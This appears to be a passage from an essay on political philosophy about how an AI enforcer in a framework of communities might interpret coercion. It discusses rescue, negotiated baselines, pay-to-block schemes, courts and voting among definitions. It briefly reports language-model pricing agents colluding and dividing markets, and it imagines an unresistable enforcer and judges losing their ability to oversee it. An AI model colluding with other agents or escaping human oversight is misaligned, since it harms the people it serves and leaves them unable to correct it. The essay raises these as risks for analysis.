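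Lester also holds that a rescue is lawful if somebody correctly judges it to be libertarian, even if some supposed authority has mistakenly forbidden it. But the rescuer and the guards she has to get past may be equally sure that they are right.

Kukathas's defenders could object that competing firms might enforce illiberal laws. David Friedman, another advocate of private law, answers a similar objection in *My Response to David Osterfeld*. He says a limited government might do the same, since a majority could vote to ban heroin or prostitution and the courts could decide wrongly. This is a fair reply, because none of the proposed procedures guarantees a particular result, but it doesn't make them equally good for someone who can't afford to subscribe to a firm.

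Competition might also fail if the enforcers were AIs. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which pricing agents built on language models settled, on their own, on prices above the competitive level or divided markets between them. Enforcers that learned to do the same could divide up the islands instead of competing for subscribers. And if one became much more capable than the rest, the others would survive only if it allowed them to.

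Narveson argues that the same libertarian principle applies in both the Federation and the Union, so they don't differ in the way Kukathas says. This argument doesn't depend on competition. The principle allows outsiders to use force to free anyone held against their will, but doesn't oblige them to. In his view, a community in the Federation that keeps slaves has no right to be left alone, and gets away with it because too few people are willing to intervene. He thinks Huckleberry Finn was right to help a slave escape.

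Kukathas's hardest case was the prisoner who can't ask for help. Narveson raises the possibility of helping "on spec", or rescuing somebody in the expectation that he will be grateful. He adds that it is often obvious what a victim wants, since almost nobody likes having his wallet stolen. Helping on spec would give the man in the barn a much better chance than the Federation does. It would be riskier for a nun in a strict convent, because a rescuer who couldn't imagine choosing her life might be certain that she would be grateful.

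Narveson believes that there is one correct principle of liberty and that people disagree about whether particular acts violate it. He admits that voluntariness is a difficult test, since people often submit to authorities and even authorise them to use force. He shares Kukathas's dislike of a final court, and thinks people can very often get a matter "settled enough to do" something about it. That may work for neighbours who know one another, but with a thousand islands and many willing rescuers, the nun's freedom to stay would depend on which rescuer reached her first.

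### Negotiating at the founding

The parties could instead agree on the terms before the framework begins. Roko suggests that the baseline rules of ELYSIUM, his proposal for individual utopias, might come from an initial AI-assisted negotiation. People would have more reason to obey a deal they had all accepted than a rule imposed by the AI's builders.

Who is represented matters a great deal. If every island sent its leaders, the elders would negotiate on behalf of the baker. Roko's proposal would prevent this by giving each person an AI Advocate. But an Advocate acts on a person's extrapolated wishes, and people disagree about how to extrapolate them, especially for a six-year-old. The Advocates can't negotiate the method themselves, because somebody has to choose it before anyone can create them. The deal will also bind people born later, who will have no Advocate at the founding.

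The parties also need to know what happens if talks fail, and whoever chooses that fallback largely decides the outcome. Suppose the elders and a liberal island are negotiating over whether shunning counts as coercion. If each island will judge itself when they can't agree, the elders lose nothing by walking out. If the enforcer will adopt the strict definition, the liberal island has no reason to compromise.

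A fallback that looks fair can still produce bad results. In a reply to Roko, Cederborg gives the example of PCEV, an earlier scheme whose fallback was a random dictator. He argues that this gives a strong advantage to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and that nobody noticed for a long time. Suppose 100 negotiators know that if they fail to agree, a lottery will let one of them dictate the rules. A cruel negotiator then has a 1 per cent chance of being able to torture everyone else, and the others will concede a lot to remove even that small risk. They have no such reason to concede anything to a kind negotiator.

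Roko later suggested that there might be no bargaining, because an aligned superintelligence could give everyone an equal share of computing power. That would avoid failed talks, but would also settle the dispute about fair baselines in favour of equal shares without asking anybody.

### Paying to block

Roko also proposed a way to settle disputes that doesn't require the parties to agree on any definitions. In ELYSIUM, what happens in a utopia is a computation. If one person spends some amount on a computation, anyone else can stop it by giving up the same amount, and the system destroys both amounts. Someone horrified by what her neighbour was doing could stop it without proving that it was torture, if she were willing to give up as much as the neighbour had spent.

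Roko thought this would protect ELYSIUM, because people who hated one thing inside it could use their own resources to stop that thing instead of attacking the entire system. Since both sides lose resources when one blocks a computation, they would also have strong reasons to negotiate first.

Cederborg objected that ten people with modest needs could use the scheme to kill nine people they disliked. Suppose all nineteen have 100 units each, and the ten need only 10 units each to live as they like. The ten can surrender 900 units, matching the nine's total, to block everything the nine would have run, including the computations that keep the nine alive. The ten then have 100 units left, which is exactly what they need to live as they like.

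They could also use their wealth to make threats. They could order one person after another to change how she lived and pay only when somebody refused, which on these numbers they could afford to do nine times.

A majority could do this on a larger scale. If 100 people have one unit each, 55 of them can give up 45 units to destroy the 45 that the rest own. This destroys 90 per cent of the resources and leaves the majority with 10 units, which Cederborg suggests it could use to hurt the minority further. Almost half the population would then strongly prefer that ELYSIUM didn't exist, which is the situation the scheme was meant to prevent.

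Roko replied that the system should forbid threats, and that a majority so determined to hurt everybody else would probably have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg answered that banning threats doesn't help when people are willing to do the harm without threatening it first. If the system forbade a majority to use blocking to destroy a minority, it would have to distinguish an attack from a sincere objection to what the minority was doing. That would be difficult, because people who burn heretics usually believe their objection is sincere.

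The scheme isn't neutral between ways of life even when nobody abuses it. Someone content with a bare room can block far more than someone whose idea of a good life uses up everything she has.

### Human courts with appeal

A human court or assembly could decide what the terms mean while the enforcer carries out its rulings. One reason to prefer this is Trivedi and colleagues' argument that, in open societies, people affected by important decisions must have recognised procedures for providing information that only they have, contesting the result and demanding reasons. They argue that an AI's decision lacks legitimacy without such a process, even if it is technically correct. They add that every objective an AI might pursue favours some values over others, so an AI that optimises one objective settles disagreements that democracies deliberately leave open.

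Suppose the enforcer can predict with near certainty that the court will rule for the baker after a six-month hearing. The baker wants to see his children tonight. The hearing would still serve a purpose, because the elders could appeal against a real ruling and the judges would have to give reasons that other people could criticise. If the enforcer acted on its own predictions, people might never discover that one was wrong.

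Trivedi and colleagues also make the practical argument that people who regard an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, get around it or withdraw, until it no longer works. This is a good warning to most governments, but a weaker one for an enforcer that no community can resist, since its rule could continue indefinitely without anyone's approval. Its designers would need another reason to care about legitimacy.

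The great advantage of a court is that later judges can overrule its decisions. They could overturn a ruling that shunning isn't coercion if it led to twenty years of misery. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide what happens while a case is pending. If a case takes three years, a boy who was fifteen when his father left will be an adult before the court rules. The enforcer could try to prevent anything irreversible in the meantime. It would then postpone a ritual that scars a girl's face, since the community can perform it later but can't undo it. It's less clear how to apply this principle to the baker's son, because nobody can give him back three years with his father or three years of the upbringing his community wanted for him.

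The communities would also argue about who sat on the court. One seat per community would give a community of ten people as much say as a community of ninety, while seats in proportion to population would give the smaller community a ninth as much say as the larger. A theocracy might reject both and insist that only clerics can judge questions of duty. Trivedi and colleagues base their case for open procedures on what open societies require, but many communities in the framework wouldn't be open societies.

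Human judges might gradually lose control without anybody taking it from them. Trivedi and colleagues imagine junior radiologists who train with an AI's annotations and learn to notice what it marks, while their seniors get worse at reading scans without help. Judges who relied on the enforcer's case summaries for thirty years might likewise keep the authority to overrule it but lose the ability to tell when they should. The court could guard against this by deciding some cases without the enforcer's help, though this would make it slower and, at least at first, its decisions would probably be worse.

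### Requiring agreement among definitions

The enforcer might avoid choosing a definition by consulting many of them and acting only where most agree. Suppose it has ten defensible definitions of coercion. For each of four practices, the table shows how many of the definitions it meets and what the enforcer would do under two rules. The numbers are invented.

| Practice | Definitions that condemn it | If 8 must condemn it | If 3 are enough |
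|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people who try to leave | 10 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Cutting leavers off from their children | 7 | Allowed | Stopped |
| Neighbours' threats to shun leavers | 5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| Warning leavers about hell | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |

The threshold doesn't affect whether the enforcer allows the beatings or the warnings, but it does determine whether it allows the two practices that people were arguing about. Shunning has the same support under both rules, but the enforcer allows it under one and stops it under the other.

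A threshold of eight condemnations is more cautious than a threshold of three about interfering with a community, but less cautious about letting a practice continue. If three condemnations are enough to stop a practice, at least eight of the ten definitions must permit it before the community may carry on. That is the same level of agreement that the higher threshold requires before the enforcer may interfere.

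If each of the ten definitions is equally likely to be right and the enforcer wants to minimize expected harm, its threshold for acting implies how it weighs wrongful interference against wrongful inaction. If it acts when eight definitions condemn a practice but not when seven do, it treats wrongful interference as between 7/3 and 4 times as bad as wrongful inaction. If it acts at three but not at two, it treats wrongful inaction as between 7/3 and 4 times as bad as wrongful interference. Kukathas would presumably prefer the first ratio and the baker the second.

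The result also depends on who compiles the list. Suppose the enforcer stops a practice when at least 60 per cent of definitions condemn it. Five of ten definitions condemn shunning, so it is allowed. A philosopher then splits one of those five into four versions that differ only in detail. Now 8 of 13 definitions condemn shunning, which is about 62 per cent, and the enforcer stops it. To prevent such tricks, somebody would have to decide when two definitions are really different, as well as which ones are defensible enough to include.

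This method is most useful when combined with a human court. The enforcer could act immediately on beatings, which every definition condemns, and refer cases of shunning to the court. It could also require more agreement for drastic responses. Three condemnations would be enough to get the baker a monthly letter from his children, but landing soldiers would require nine. Most complainants would then get some help quickly. The court would still have to decide how much each response may demand of a community, but it would hear fewer cases and have more time for each.

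### Who decides today

No AI polices a framework of communities yet, but AI companies already write down how their models should treat some of the same notions. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Its tests of whether power is legitimate include whether people gained it through a fair process or through fraud, coercion or deception, and whether others can hold them to account. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell its models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, whether by manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. These are sensible instructions for a chatbot, but they don't settle whether the elders coerced the baker. Each company writes and revises its own document, so it is the only interpreter for its own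 models. People who dislike one company's rules can use another company's model, but they would have no alternative if one enforcer governed every island.
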